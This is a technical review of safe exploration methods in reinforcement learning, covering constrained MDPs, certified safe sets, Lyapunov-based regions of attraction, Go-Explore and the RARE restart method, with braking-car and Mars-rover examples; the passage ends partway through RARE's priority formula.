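# Safe Exploration in Continuous State and Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning Agents

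## Background: learning by trial when some errors cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns how to act by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. It has produced programs that play chess and Go well, and researchers have applied it to robot hands, chip layout and simulated insulin pumps. A program that loses a game of Go can start another, but a robot that tries a bad action may break a joint, and further learning won't repair it. Safe exploration means learning by trial while limiting harm. Some authors mean harm during training and others mean harm by the finished policy, and a method that reduces one can increase the other.

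The strongest guarantees exist for problems with a finite number of states and actions. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the methods behind those guarantees do not scale well to continuous problems, where positions, speeds and motor commands are real numbers.

### The decision problem

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy, written π, gives an action for each state, or a probability for each possible action. Training usually runs in episodes, which begin in a starting state and end at a goal, at a failure or when time runs out.

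The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, usually close to 1. Outcomes depend partly on chance, so the same policy can earn different returns from the same state. The value Vπ(s) is the average return that policy π earns from state s, and V∗(s) is the best value any policy can achieve from there.

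The agent starts without knowing the transition rule, so it has to learn what actions do by taking them, including actions that look worse than the current best one. This is the exploration problem. A common method, ε-greedy exploration, picks a random action with probability ε and the action that looks best otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 steps in an episode, the agent picks about 100 actions at random, whatever state the machine is in.

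Conventional algorithms assume ergodicity, meaning that from any state, a suitable policy can eventually reach any other. This assumption makes reckless exploration tolerable. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) points out that it fails in many practical applications, because an agent cannot recover on its own after a catastrophic action.

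### Racetrack and the two-motor robot

Racetrack began as a pen-and-paper game and became a standard test problem. *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Gros, Höller and colleagues, 2020) uses a version in which a car moves over a grid from a start line to a goal line. The state is the car's cell and velocity, both in whole numbers. At each step the agent changes the velocity by −1, 0 or 1 in each of two dimensions, which makes nine possible actions. The road is wet, so with probability 0.1 the change does not take effect. The car crashes if it leaves the map or if the straight line from its old cell to its new one meets a wall. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal, −50 for crashing and 0 for every other step. The game ends when the car reaches the goal or crashes.

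A map of 40 by 30 cells with velocities from −5 to 5 in each dimension would have 145,200 states, few enough for a computer to store a value for each in a table.

Safety-Gymnasium's *Car* is a simulated robot with two independently driven wheels and a third that rolls freely. An action is a pair of real numbers between −1 and 1, one for each driven wheel, and the agent must coordinate the two to steer or move forward. The robot's own sensors return 24 real numbers at each step. A space is continuous in this sense when its members are lists of real numbers that can vary smoothly within a range. Time still advances in steps, as it does in Racetrack.

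The robot will almost never be in exactly the same state twice, so the agent has to infer what it knows about a new state from similar ones. The agent also cannot list all its actions and compare them. Scherer (2025), in *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*, objects that dividing each motor's range into bins to make such a list possible scales poorly and loses fine control. With ten settings per motor, two motors have 100 combinations and ten motors have ten billion. Testing is also harder, because infinitely many states remain untested however many an engineer tries.

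### A car that has not crashed yet

A simple example will serve throughout. A car drives straight towards a wall. Its distance from the wall is D, its speed is v, and its brakes can slow it by at most b metres per second in each second. Under full braking it travels v²/(2b) metres before it stands still, so it can stop in time only if

v² ≤ 2bD.

If b = 2 m/s² and D = 9 m, the right-hand side is 36, and the highest speed from which the car can still stop is 6 m/s. At 7 m/s it would need 12.25 m. It has not crashed yet, but even under full braking it will hit the wall about 1.7 seconds later at 3.6 m/s. To stop in time, the driver had to start braking fully when the wall was 12.25 m away, just under half a second earlier.

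An unsafe state is one in which the failure has already happened, here contact with the wall. A doomed state, such as 9 m away at 7 m/s, is not yet unsafe, but no available policy can avoid reaching an unsafe state from it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) calls such states "dead-ends". A recoverable state, such as 9 m away at 5 m/s, is one from which some policy (here, braking now) keeps the car out of unsafe states from then on. An agent penalized only on impact therefore receives the penalty after the decisive mistake, and has to work out which earlier action caused the crash.

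*Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) gives the same inequality for a car approaching a stoplight. The general principle there is that the safety of a choice depends on the states the system could reach afterwards.

Racetrack has doomed states too. A car moving at four cells per step that brakes at every step covers three, two and then one more cell before it stops, so it needs six free cells ahead. With exactly six, all four braking actions must take effect, and on the wet road the chance of that is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. When outcomes depend on chance, "recoverable" must therefore be defined with a probability. Because Racetrack has finitely many states, a program can still label each one. In the braking example, by contrast, the border between recoverable and doomed states is a curve, and speeds of 6.0 m/s and 6.1 m/s at the same distance lie on opposite sides of it.

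The agent may not know where the curve lies. If it knows only that b is at least 1.5 m/s², the highest speed it can justify at 9 m is 5.2 m/s, although the true limit may be 6 m/s. In *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, Saligrama (2026) calls the first action that leaves no safe continuation under at least one still-plausible model of the system a "commitment". Evidence produced by that action arrives too late to justify taking it.

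### Failure, limit or budget

Authors may mean quite different things by "safety". The simplest convention treats a failure as an event that ends the episode, as a crash does in Racetrack. Scherer applies this convention to robots and stops the episode at the first safety violation of any kind. Under this convention, the natural requirement is an upper limit on the probability that an episode contains a failure.

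Another convention sets a limit, such as a maximum speed or temperature, that the agent must respect at every step. Respecting it earlier in the episode does not excuse a later violation. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) associates this version with extremely safety-critical uses such as planetary exploration and healthcare, where the limit must hold even while the agent is learning. The limit may also change over time, as the speed limit does for a car travelling along a road.

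The most popular convention is a budget for expected cost. It turns the MDP into a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which has a cost c for each step alongside the reward r. The task is to find the policy π that solves

maximize E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]  subject to  E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, E is the average over all random outcomes when the agent follows π, and d is the budget. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget. Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of this form to cost having the same mathematical structure as reward. An algorithm can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and otherwise work much as it would without the constraint, adjusting the weight until the cost is within budget.

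A budget on expected cost can cap the probability of failure if every step in an unsafe state costs 1, every other step costs 0, and costs are not discounted. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.01 keeps the chance of failure at or below 1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and aerial robots, builds its constraint this way. However, a policy can keep its failure probability at 1% and still exceed the budget. If it has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone and staying there for 50 steps, its expected cost is 0.5, fifty times the budget.

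The guarantee does not hold for a discounted sum. With γ = 0.99, a crash counted as 1 at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the sum, so a policy that always crashes at step 500 would stay within the budget of 0.01. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that for episodes of fixed length the error shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ, and gives a tighter budget that removes the error.

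Average cost also doesn't show how harm is distributed. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 in every episode has the same expected cost as one that incurs 100 in one episode out of a hundred and none in the rest. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object to the budget for this reason and propose measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode. Whether this measure is appropriate depends on the machine, because overheating gets worse the longer it lasts, but a single step against a wall may be enough to cause damage.

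### Harm in training and harm afterwards

Many CMDP algorithms respect the budget only once they have converged, and Vignola and colleagues warn that they may violate it before then. In one task tested by Eckel and colleagues, an agent moves in a plane towards a target inside a forbidden region, with a cost limit of 5 per episode. A constrained version of soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for continuous actions, was the only one of the three compared here to finish within the limit, with an average cost of 3.3 against 7.0 and 9.4 for its rivals. During training, however, it had the longest unbroken violations. In the first third of training, they filled 62% of the episode, averaged over the worst tenth of cases, against 49% and 46% for the rivals, and it remained worse than both on this measure until the end. The ranking should carry little weight, because the task is small, each algorithm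 had only three runs, and one rival had a slightly higher share of unsafe steps overall. But the results do show that an algorithm can finish within its cost limit despite long violations during training.

How much errors during training matter depends on where the training takes place. A crash in a simulator wastes some computing time, while a crash on a physical machine can lead to repairs or an injury. Scherer considers the safety of the fully trained agent even more essential than safety in training, because failures in deployment can be catastrophic. That ranking is reasonable for an agent that finishes learning in simulation, but it does not help when an agent learns on the machine itself, because every training episode is then also an episode of use. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, therefore require the policy used in every training episode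 to satisfy the cost budget. This requirement applies to the policy's average cost, so an individual episode can still exceed the budget.

Learning safely on the machine requires prior knowledge of how the system behaves. Without it, Vignola and colleagues observe, nobody can certify any policy as safe, including the one the agent starts with. The knowledge may come from recorded data or from a simulator with a known margin of error. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) describe safety throughout learning and operation as a longstanding goal that existing approaches struggle to reach. Their method first learns a policy from recorded data, then deploys it cautiously.

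### Two words with two meanings

State restoration here means resetting a simulator to a stored state so that a new episode starts there, rather than driving a machine back to safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced RARE (regret and state restoration in evaluation-based deep reinforcement learning), which uses restoration to practise where the policy is weak. The stored state may well be dangerous. If the simulator has no restore function, RARE can use a separate policy to travel from a starting state to the stored state and practise there.

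Unlike a simulator reset, steering back to safety must obey the laws of motion. A recovery policy is a learned policy that steers the agent from risky states towards safe ones, without proof that it succeeds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* trains one alongside a separate policy for the task. A backup policy is one that its designers know or have proved, under stated assumptions, to keep the agent safe when it starts in a given set of states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), a backup policy takes over whenever the learner proposes an action that compares poorly on safety with what the backup policy would do. A simulator can instantly move the car from 9 m and 7 m/s back to 20 m and at rest, but a recovery or backup policy can only soften the impact.

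"Regret" measures a shortfall in performance, either from one state or over the whole of learning. State regret is the gap V∗(s) − Vπ(s) between the best achievable value from a state and the current policy's value from it. RARE estimates state regret to decide where to practise. A state with low regret can still be unsafe. If value is the probability of avoiding the wall, the best achievable value at 9 m and 7 m/s is 0, so every policy has a state regret of 0 there.

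Cumulative regret adds up what the agent loses over all N training episodes:

R(N) = Σₙ (J(π∗) − J(πₙ)).

J is a policy's average return from the starting states, πₙ is the policy in episode n, and π∗ is the best policy that respects the safety constraint. Suppose π∗ earns 100 per episode and the agent's policies earn 40, 70 and 100 in its first three. The cumulative regret is 60 + 30 + 0 = 90. Simple regret is the gap for the final policy only, which is 0 here. Neither measures damage. A car that never leaves its parking place harms nobody but earns nothing, so its cumulative regret grows by 100 every episode. Regret bounds for safe learning prove that an agent's regret can grow more slowly than this without the agent breaking the safety constraint during learning.

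## Which states are safe to enter: from finite sets to regions

An agent driving a car out of its parking place needs exact definitions of unsafe, doomed and recoverable states to determine which states it may enter.

### Four kinds of state

Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, assuming for now that chance plays no role. The designer specifies the unsafe states. In the braking example, coming to rest exactly at the wall counts as stopping in time. The recoverable states are the largest set K that contains no unsafe state and in which every state s has some action a with f(s, a) in K, so an agent in K can stay there forever. A state is doomed if it is neither unsafe nor in K. The certified safe set contains the states that the agent has so far shown to be in K, given its data and assumptions.

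In the braking example with b = 2 m/s², K consists of the states with v² ≤ 4D. An agent that knows only that b is at least 1.5 m/s² can certify the states with v² ≤ 3D.

| Distance D | Speed v | v² | 3D | 4D | Kind of state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m | 5 m/s | 25 | 27 | 36 | recoverable and certified |
| 9 m | 5.5 m/s | 30.25 | 27 | 36 | recoverable, not certified |
| 9 m | 7 m/s | 49 | 27 | 36 | doomed |
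| 0 m | 3.6 m/s | 13 | 0 | 0 | unsafe |

Testing the brakes at lower speeds could bring the state at 5.5 m/s into the certified set, but no data could bring in the state at 7 m/s.

When there are finitely many states and the agent knows f, a program can compute K by deletion. It starts with all states that are not unsafe and deletes every state from which no action leads to a remaining one. It repeats the deletion step until no more states are deleted. The remaining states form K, and the deleted states are doomed. If outcomes are random, as on Racetrack's wet road, the program computes the highest achievable probability of staying safe from each state, and the designer decides how high that probability must be.

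Distances and speeds are real numbers, so the program cannot go through them one by one. It could divide the plane of distances and speeds into cells and label each cell, but some cells contain both recoverable and doomed states. In the cell with D from 8 to 9 m and v from 5 to 6 m/s, the corner at 9 m and 5 m/s is recoverable because 25 ≤ 36, while the corner at 8 m and 6 m/s is doomed because 36 > 32. The states above the border v = 2√D are doomed, and they make up about 17% of the cell's area. Labeling the whole cell recoverable would let the agent enter states from which it will hit the wall, while labeling it doomed would keep the agent out of the 83% that is recoverable.

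Smaller cells waste less, but the border still runs through some of them. Halving the cell width in each dimension multiplies the number of cells by four here, and by almost 17 million for a state of 24 numbers, which is how many the sensors of the *Car* robot return.

### Being able to come home

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gave the first influential definition for finite problems. It is stricter than recoverability because the agent must be able to return to its home state whenever someone recalls it. For example, a robot helicopter learning to fly has to land when its fuel runs low. A rover parked at the bottom of a crater is in no danger, so its state is recoverable, but it does not meet this definition if it cannot climb out.

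The agent does not know the transition rule, so it holds a belief, which assigns a probability to each rule it considers possible. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy such that

E[probability of reaching home from S_T] ≥ δ.

S_T is the state at the moment of recall, T is random, and E averages over both the belief and chance. With δ = 0.98, the agent must get home in 98% of cases. It must use the same return policy for every transition rule in the belief, so knowing that some way back exists does not help if that way leads up under one rule and left under another.

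Moldovan and Abbeel also show by counterexample that safety labels on states are not always enough. In a small MDP, one policy returns home with probability 0.8 and another always ends in a trap, although both pass through the same state and use the same first action. When every visit to a state carries some risk, safety also depends on how often the agent visits it. Labels on states are adequate when transitions are deterministic, but otherwise they must include a probability.

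Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all cases in reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel instead use a stricter test that a computer can carry out. The test averages the possible transition rules into one and subtracts a penalty wherever they disagree.

To see why the penalty is necessary, suppose a gate on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, so an agent that keeps trying almost surely gets through. Its true chance is only 0.5. The penalty for such a move is 0.5, which lowers the computed chance to 0. With the penalty, the test never overstates the chance of return, but it can reject policies that are δ-safe.

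They tested the method on a simulated rover, using height data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars divided into 20 m squares. The rover could climb slopes of at most 5 degrees. Without a safety constraint it soon got stuck in a crater, and over 15,000 steps it reduced the entropy of its height map, a measure of uncertainty, by 3,214. With the constraint set at δ = 0.98 the reduction was 7,680, and at δ = 0.70 it was 35,975. Contrary to the usual expectation, the rover explored more with the constraint, because without it the rover got stuck early and learned little afterward. Planning took about 6 seconds per step at δ = 0.98, compared with 1.6 seconds without the constraint.

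### SafeMDP: growing a certified set from a seed

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) reduces this computation by separating two questions that the belief combined. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that each action leads to a single next state, which the agent knows. The agent doesn't know each state's safety value g(s), which must not be below a threshold h in any state it visits. For a rover, g could describe how steep the ground is.

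The agent starts from a safe seed, a set of states that its designers know to be safe and within which it can travel from any state to any other. A single state is enough if some action leads back to it.

The agent then takes noisy measurements of g and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function and estimates the uncertainty of the prediction at every point. If the prediction at s has mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ(s), the agent assumes that g(s) lies between μ(s) − √β σ(s) and μ(s) + √β σ(s). A larger β widens the interval and makes it more likely to contain g(s). The agent keeps only the part of each new interval that overlaps the earlier ones, so the lower bound l(s) never falls and the certified set never shrinks.

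To judge states it has not visited, the agent uses a Lipschitz constant L, a bound on how fast g can change per unit of distance. A state s passes if the certified set contains a state s′ with

l(s′) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ h.

Suppose l(s′) = 0.9, h = 0.5 and L = 2. The bound falls from 0.9 to 0.5 over a distance of 0.2, so the measurements at s′ certify every state within 0.2 of it as safe. At that distance the bound equals the threshold, and the agent can go no further without new data. If it travels there and its measurements raise the lower bound to 0.8, it can extend the set by another 0.15. This guarantee depends on L being correct. If g can change by 4 per unit, a state 0.2 away from s′ may have a value of only 0.1.

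The rule shows that a state is not unsafe, but the state could still be doomed, or the agent could get stuck there. SafeMDP therefore applies two more tests. The agent must be able to reach the new state in one step from the certified set, and it must be able to return to that set through only states that pass the rule. With finitely many states and known transitions, a program can run both tests by searching the states.

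The agent measures only at expanders, which are certified states where a favourable measurement would let it add new states to the set. It picks the expander with the widest interval, travels there by the shortest safe path, measures, and updates the intervals and the set. It stops when no expander has an interval wider than a chosen accuracy ε.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters a state below the threshold during training and finds the whole area that any algorithm with accuracy ε could safely reach. (Here δ is the permitted chance of failure, whereas for Moldovan and Abbeel it was the required chance of success.) Their bound on the number of measurements is finite but increases with the number of safely reachable states. It grows without limit as the grid over the same terrain becomes finer, so the theorem does not extend directly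 to continuous spaces.

The test used a smaller area at the same coordinates on Mars, 120 m by 70 m, divided into 1 m squares. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the safety threshold was 25. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of a crater it could not have returned from. Without the return test, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path onward. A version that kept the return test but ignored the threshold crossed the crater's edge and eventually tried an unsafe action, as did random exploration. A version without expanders stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

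The comparison is good evidence for using both tests together. It doesn't test the theorem, because the experiment fixed β at 2, a value meant to provide safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run. The experiment also classified states directly from the Gaussian process and used L only to choose expanders.

### The same search with less computing

The computation for an exact Gaussian process update grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, keep the seed, the Lipschitz rule and the tests for reaching and returning, but replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, stores a few running sums for each state. A new measurement changes only the sums of states within a fixed distance λ, so the update time does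 not grow with the amount of data.

This works because the state space is finite. The algorithm needs a list of states to keep sums for, and its confidence bound contains the logarithm of the number of states, which would be infinite in a continuous space. The set of actions is also finite, and the agent must know both the transitions and L. However many measurements the agent takes, the interval around each estimate extends at least L · λ on either side, which is 0.08 with the values used in the experiments (L = 0.08 and λ = 1).

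On a 40-by-40 grid with Martian height data, CoLSafe-MDP explored in 0.79 seconds and SNO-MDP in 10.73 seconds. SNO-MDP combines SafeMDP-style exploration with learning a reward. Including the second phase, in which the agent pursues the reward, CoLSafe-MDP took about 36 seconds and SNO-MDP about 87. CoLSafe-MDP never violated the safety constraint, and SNO-MDP violated it once.

Murali and colleagues also report nearly three times as many certified states, 1,979 against 674. That result can't be relied on as reported, because the grid has only 1,600 cells and a sixth of them are unsafe. The version of SNO-MDP in the comparison is also designed to stop expanding its set early. The saving in computing time is credible, since it follows from how the updates work. However, their method needs more iterations, and for a physical rover an extra drive may matter far more than an extra second of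 computing.

### Regions in place of lists

An inequality such as v² ≤ 4D describes a region containing infinitely many states. To use such an inequality, an agent needs a reason to believe that the region is safe to be in. Control theory provides two such reasons.

A set of states is invariant under a policy if a system that starts in the set and follows the policy never leaves it. The set v² ≤ 4D is invariant under full braking. Over x metres of braking, v² falls by 2bx, which is 4x, and 4D also falls by 4x. Their difference stays the same until the car stops, so a car that starts in the set stays in it. The set K of recoverable states is the largest set that contains no unsafe states and is invariant under some policy.

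A region of attraction is an invariant set from which the system also converges to one goal state. Full braking does not produce one, because where the car stops depends on where it started. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* notes that a region of attraction keeps the system within its limits if the whole region lies inside them. Convergence alone does not guarantee this, since a pendulum may swing through an angle at which it hits something before it settles upright.

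SafeMDP's tests also apply to regions. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) admits a location only if the system can safely reach it and safely return to the certified set, both within a fixed time and along paths that obey its dynamics. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) starts from a region that is invariant under a given backup policy and plans a return to it over several steps.

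### Learning a region of attraction

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, extend the idea of a growing certified set to continuous states and actions. They use a Lyapunov function W, which is 0 at the goal state and positive everywhere else. Suppose that under policy π

W(f(x, π(x))) < W(x)

for every state x other than the goal with W(x) ≤ c. Then the states with W(x) ≤ c form a region of attraction. W resembles the height of a bowl with its rim at c. Each step takes the system downhill, so it cannot cross the rim, and it eventually arrives at the bottom. The advantage is that a condition on single steps replaces a question about endless trajectories. Finding a suitable W is difficult in general. For mechanical systems the energy is often a good candidate, and in their experiments Berkenkamp and colleagues use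 the policy's expected future cost.

The agent has only a rough physical model of f and learns the model's error with a Gaussian process. Together they give an upper bound u(x) on W after the next step, and the agent requires u(x) < W(x).

It cannot check this at infinitely many states, so the grid returns. Let every state lie within a distance τ of some grid point, and let L′ bound how fast the change in W over one step can vary from state to state. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that it is enough to show

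u(x) < W(x) − L′ · τ

at each grid point in the region. With L′ = 10 and τ = 0.01, W must fall by more than 0.1 at every grid point, and the states in between are then certain to go downhill too. This margin is what the labelled cells of the braking example lacked. Very close to the goal, W is itself smaller than the margin and cannot fall by that much, so the method relies there on an initial policy that its designers already know to be safe.

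The constant L′ combines the Lipschitz constants of W, the dynamics and the policy, and the agent needs bounds on all three. The number of grid points also grows quickly with the dimension of the state. With 100 values per dimension, a two-dimensional state needs 10,000 points and a six-dimensional state needs a trillion. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a grid that is finer only where necessary.

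To learn, the agent may try an action other than its policy's choice, provided that the upper bound on W after the next step is at most c. The system is then still in the region after that step, and the current policy can bring it back. Among the permitted state-action pairs, the agent chooses the one whose outcome is most uncertain. It then updates the model, improves the policy and computes a new c. In theory, the certified region grows until it matches what an ideal learner with the same smoothness assumptions could certify. The proof requires solving an optimization problem exactly, which is intractable in general. The practical version solves it approximately, which preserves the safety guarantee but not the guarantee of full exploration.

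Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this version on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to balance upright. Beyond a certain angle the motor is too weak to keep the rod from falling, so those angles are doomed states. The rough model assumed too small a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown but still lay within the true one, the neural-network policy balanced the rod much better, and the rod had never fallen. This shows that the method can work in two dimensions. As in the SafeMDP test, they set the width of the confidence intervals with a fixed factor of 2 instead of the theoretical value, so the claim of high probability holds for each state separately, not for all states jointly.

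A rough model alone would not have been enough. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) reports a similar pendulum experiment in which a model with the wrong mass and friction gave a region that was too large and contained unsafe states. The learning algorithm started from angles within 5 degrees of upright, and its estimate stayed conservative.

Newer methods still report their gains mostly on small problems. In a two-dimensional test, *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) enlarged its certified set by about 27.7% over 12 iterations without violating a constraint. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) avoids storing a safe set, because tracking a complicated one without a fine grid can be prohibitively hard. Instead, it learns a continuous safety function and uses it to check whether a given state belongs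 to the safe set when needed. This does not by itself prove anything about states it has not checked.

### Getting to the state that needs measuring

Berkenkamp and colleagues measure at the most uncertain state and action anywhere in the certified region, and their analysis relies on the strong assumption that the system can get there. A simulator can be reset to the chosen state, but a physical pendulum needs a controller to take it there. The certified policy is not generally suitable, because it steers towards the upright position and passes only through the states on its way.

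They criticize earlier methods for requiring resets and concede that unreachable states limit any exploration scheme in practice. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, which develops the same algorithm further, calls the scheme idealized because it can drive the system to any desired state and must return to the safe set after one step.

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) explicitly assumes that there is a region from which someone can reset the system to its starting conditions, and at least one control that brings the system back to that region with high probability. Some systems meet this assumption more easily than others. Drones and driving robots can usually be reset, at least during training, but a batch chemical reactor can often be reset only before irreversible reactions begin. In a simulator, the reset region can cover the entire state space.

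## Restarting training from stored states: the RARE method in finite problems

RARE starts training episodes from stored simulator states, so an agent can practise a difficult corner hundreds of times without driving to it first. It aims to reduce harm by the finished policy rather than harm during training. The method keeps an archive of visited states, an idea from an algorithm for exploring video games, and regularly tests the policy while it is learning.

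### Go-Explore's archive

The archive comes from Go-Explore, a family of algorithms for tasks with rare rewards, first described in *Go-Explore* (2019). In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) trace the failures of earlier algorithms to two faults. One is detachment, in which the algorithm loses track of a promising area it has already visited. The other is derailment, in which random actions throw the agent off course as it returns to the place it should explore from. If 5% of actions are random and the way back takes 60 exact steps, the agent returns without a random action only about 5% of the time.

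Go-Explore avoids both faults by separating returning to a state from exploring beyond it. It picks a state from the archive, restores the simulator to that state, takes random actions from there and adds any new states to the archive. Most problems have too many states to store, so Go-Explore groups similar states into cells and keeps only the best route found so far to each cell. In Atari games, two screens belong to the same cell if they look alike when shrunk to a much smaller image.

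Selection favours cells that the agent has rarely chosen or seen. *TopoExplore* (2026), which builds on Go-Explore, gives a selection formula in which each count v of times a cell was chosen or seen adds w · (1/(v + ε₁))ᵖ + ε₂ to the cell's score. This amount shrinks as v grows but never reaches zero. Cells with unvisited neighbours get a bonus.

The stored routes are fixed lists of actions, which may fail when chance changes an outcome. A second phase, called robustification, therefore uses them as demonstrations to train a policy that works despite randomness. On the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the resulting policies scored 43,791 on average, compared with a previous best of 11,618. Ecoffet and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm with nine joints to put an object on a chosen shelf. The arm succeeded in 99% of trials, whereas a standard algorithm found no reward in a billion frames.

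None of this accounts for safety. A frequently visited state drops in priority even if the agent still crashes from it half the time.

### Testing the policy while it learns

In *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, Gros, Höller and colleagues (2021) proposed interrupting training at regular intervals to measure how well the current policy does from different starting states. They measure this with deep statistical model checking (DSMC), which runs a neural policy many times from one state to estimate a quantity with a stated error and confidence.

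That quantity can be something other than the reward. *DSMC Evaluation Stages with Restart* (Müller, 2022) compares two cars on a Racetrack map. One reaches the goal in 29 steps by driving fast and close to the walls, and the other takes 37 steps down the middle of the track. With a reward of 100 at the goal and γ = 0.99, the first run has a return of 75.5 and the second 69.6, so the riskier run looks better. According to *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023), the extended version of the 2021 paper, raising the penalty for a crash can lead the policy to learn to drive in circles. Evaluation stages keep the reward unchanged and give the car more practice from places from which it rarely reaches the goal.

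Let E be the measured value of a starting region on a scale from 0 to 1. If all regions were equally likely at first, the chance of starting the next episode in a region becomes proportional to 1 − E + εₚ, where the constant εₚ keeps every region's chance above zero. With εₚ = 0.2, two regions with values of 0.9 and 0.5 get weights of 0.3 and 0.7, so the agent starts in the weaker one 70% of the time. In Racetrack experiments, evaluation stages reduced the variance in return between starting cells by up to about 40%.

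The car in those experiments could start on any free cell of the map. Many tasks, however, always begin in the same few states, and testing from only those reveals little about the rest. Müller therefore stored some of the states visited during training and used them as additional starting states.

Müller's main experiments used deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to predict the return of each possible action and then takes the action with the highest prediction. The network learns from random samples of past steps kept in a replay buffer. A variant called prioritized replay samples steps with large prediction errors more often. When every ordinary episode began on the starting line, neither algorithm learned to reach the goal on Hansen-bigger, the map with the longest drive. With restarts from stored states, the best agents reached it with high probability even when the program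 chose the states at random, so restarting mattered more on this map than the exact choice of states.

The gains on the Maze map were smaller, at most 15%, and less certain, because Müller reports the best agent of each type, chosen from 20 training runs for each restart strategy but only 5 for each baseline. Restarts also did not make up for a weak base algorithm. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly and has no replay buffer, the best agents reached the goal from the starting line only on the easiest map, despite four times as many training episodes.

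### One round of RARE

Gros and colleagues keep the restarts and the tests, and add an estimate of state regret. RARE alternates between learning and evaluation stages. In the experiments, evaluations began after a warm-up of 10,000 episodes and were repeated every 10,000 episodes.

Each episode in the learning stage begins in one of the task's initial states or in a state from the archive. The program restores that state, and the agent acts from there following its base algorithm, recording its steps and learning from them. The program then selects which visited states are relevant enough to store for the next evaluation. It can measure relevance by value error or novelty.

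The value error compares the network's predictions for two successive states:

|V(sₜ) − (V(sₜ₊₁) + rₜ)|

If the network predicts a value of 60 for a state and the next step is a crash with a reward of −20 and no further rewards, the error is |60 − (−20)| = 80. Such a large error suggests that the network's prediction for that state is still inaccurate. On a slippery road, however, the error may also reflect bad luck, because a correct prediction averages over good and bad outcomes and so differs from any single one.

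Two neural networks measure novelty. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to predict the first one's output for the states that the agent visits. Its predictions become accurate only for familiar states, so a large prediction error marks a state as new.

At the start of the evaluation stage, the program merges the new states with the old archive and reduces the result to a fixed size. One reduction strategy divides the states into clusters and keeps the most relevant state from each. The other starts with the most relevant state overall and repeatedly adds the state farthest from those already chosen, to cover as much of the state space as possible.

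Scherer reports that the code groups stored states by their position on the map. This can hide differences in speed. In the braking example, a car 9 m from the wall is recoverable at 5 m/s but not at 7 m/s, yet both states would fall into the same group.

The program next uses DSMC to measure the value E(s) of every initial and archived state, which may be the average return or the probability of reaching the goal. It scales all values to lie between 0 and 1 and estimates the regret as

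R̂(s) = E_best(s) − E(s).

E_best(s) is the best value recorded in earlier evaluations for states close to s, or 1 if no nearby state has been evaluated. It is used in place of the best achievable value, which is unknown, so the quality of the estimate depends on those nearby results. Finally, the program turns the regrets into priorities for the next learning stage.

### From regret to priorities

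An agent that trains only from archived states may forget how to handle the actual start of the task. RARE therefore weights archived states by ψ, the average value of the initial states limited to a fixed range, and initial states by 1 − ψ. If the agent does badly from the initial states, ψ falls and more training starts from them. The lower limit on ψ keeps the archive in use even when the agent never reaches the goal from the initial states. Müller considers this limit essential on Hansen-bigger, where the agent otherwise could not have used the archived states until it had found the goal without them.

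The variant called RAREID changes where episodes begin. The chance of starting in state s is proportional to

(1 − ψ) · (R̂(s) + εₚ) for an initial state, and
ψ · (R̂(s) + εₚ) for an archived state.

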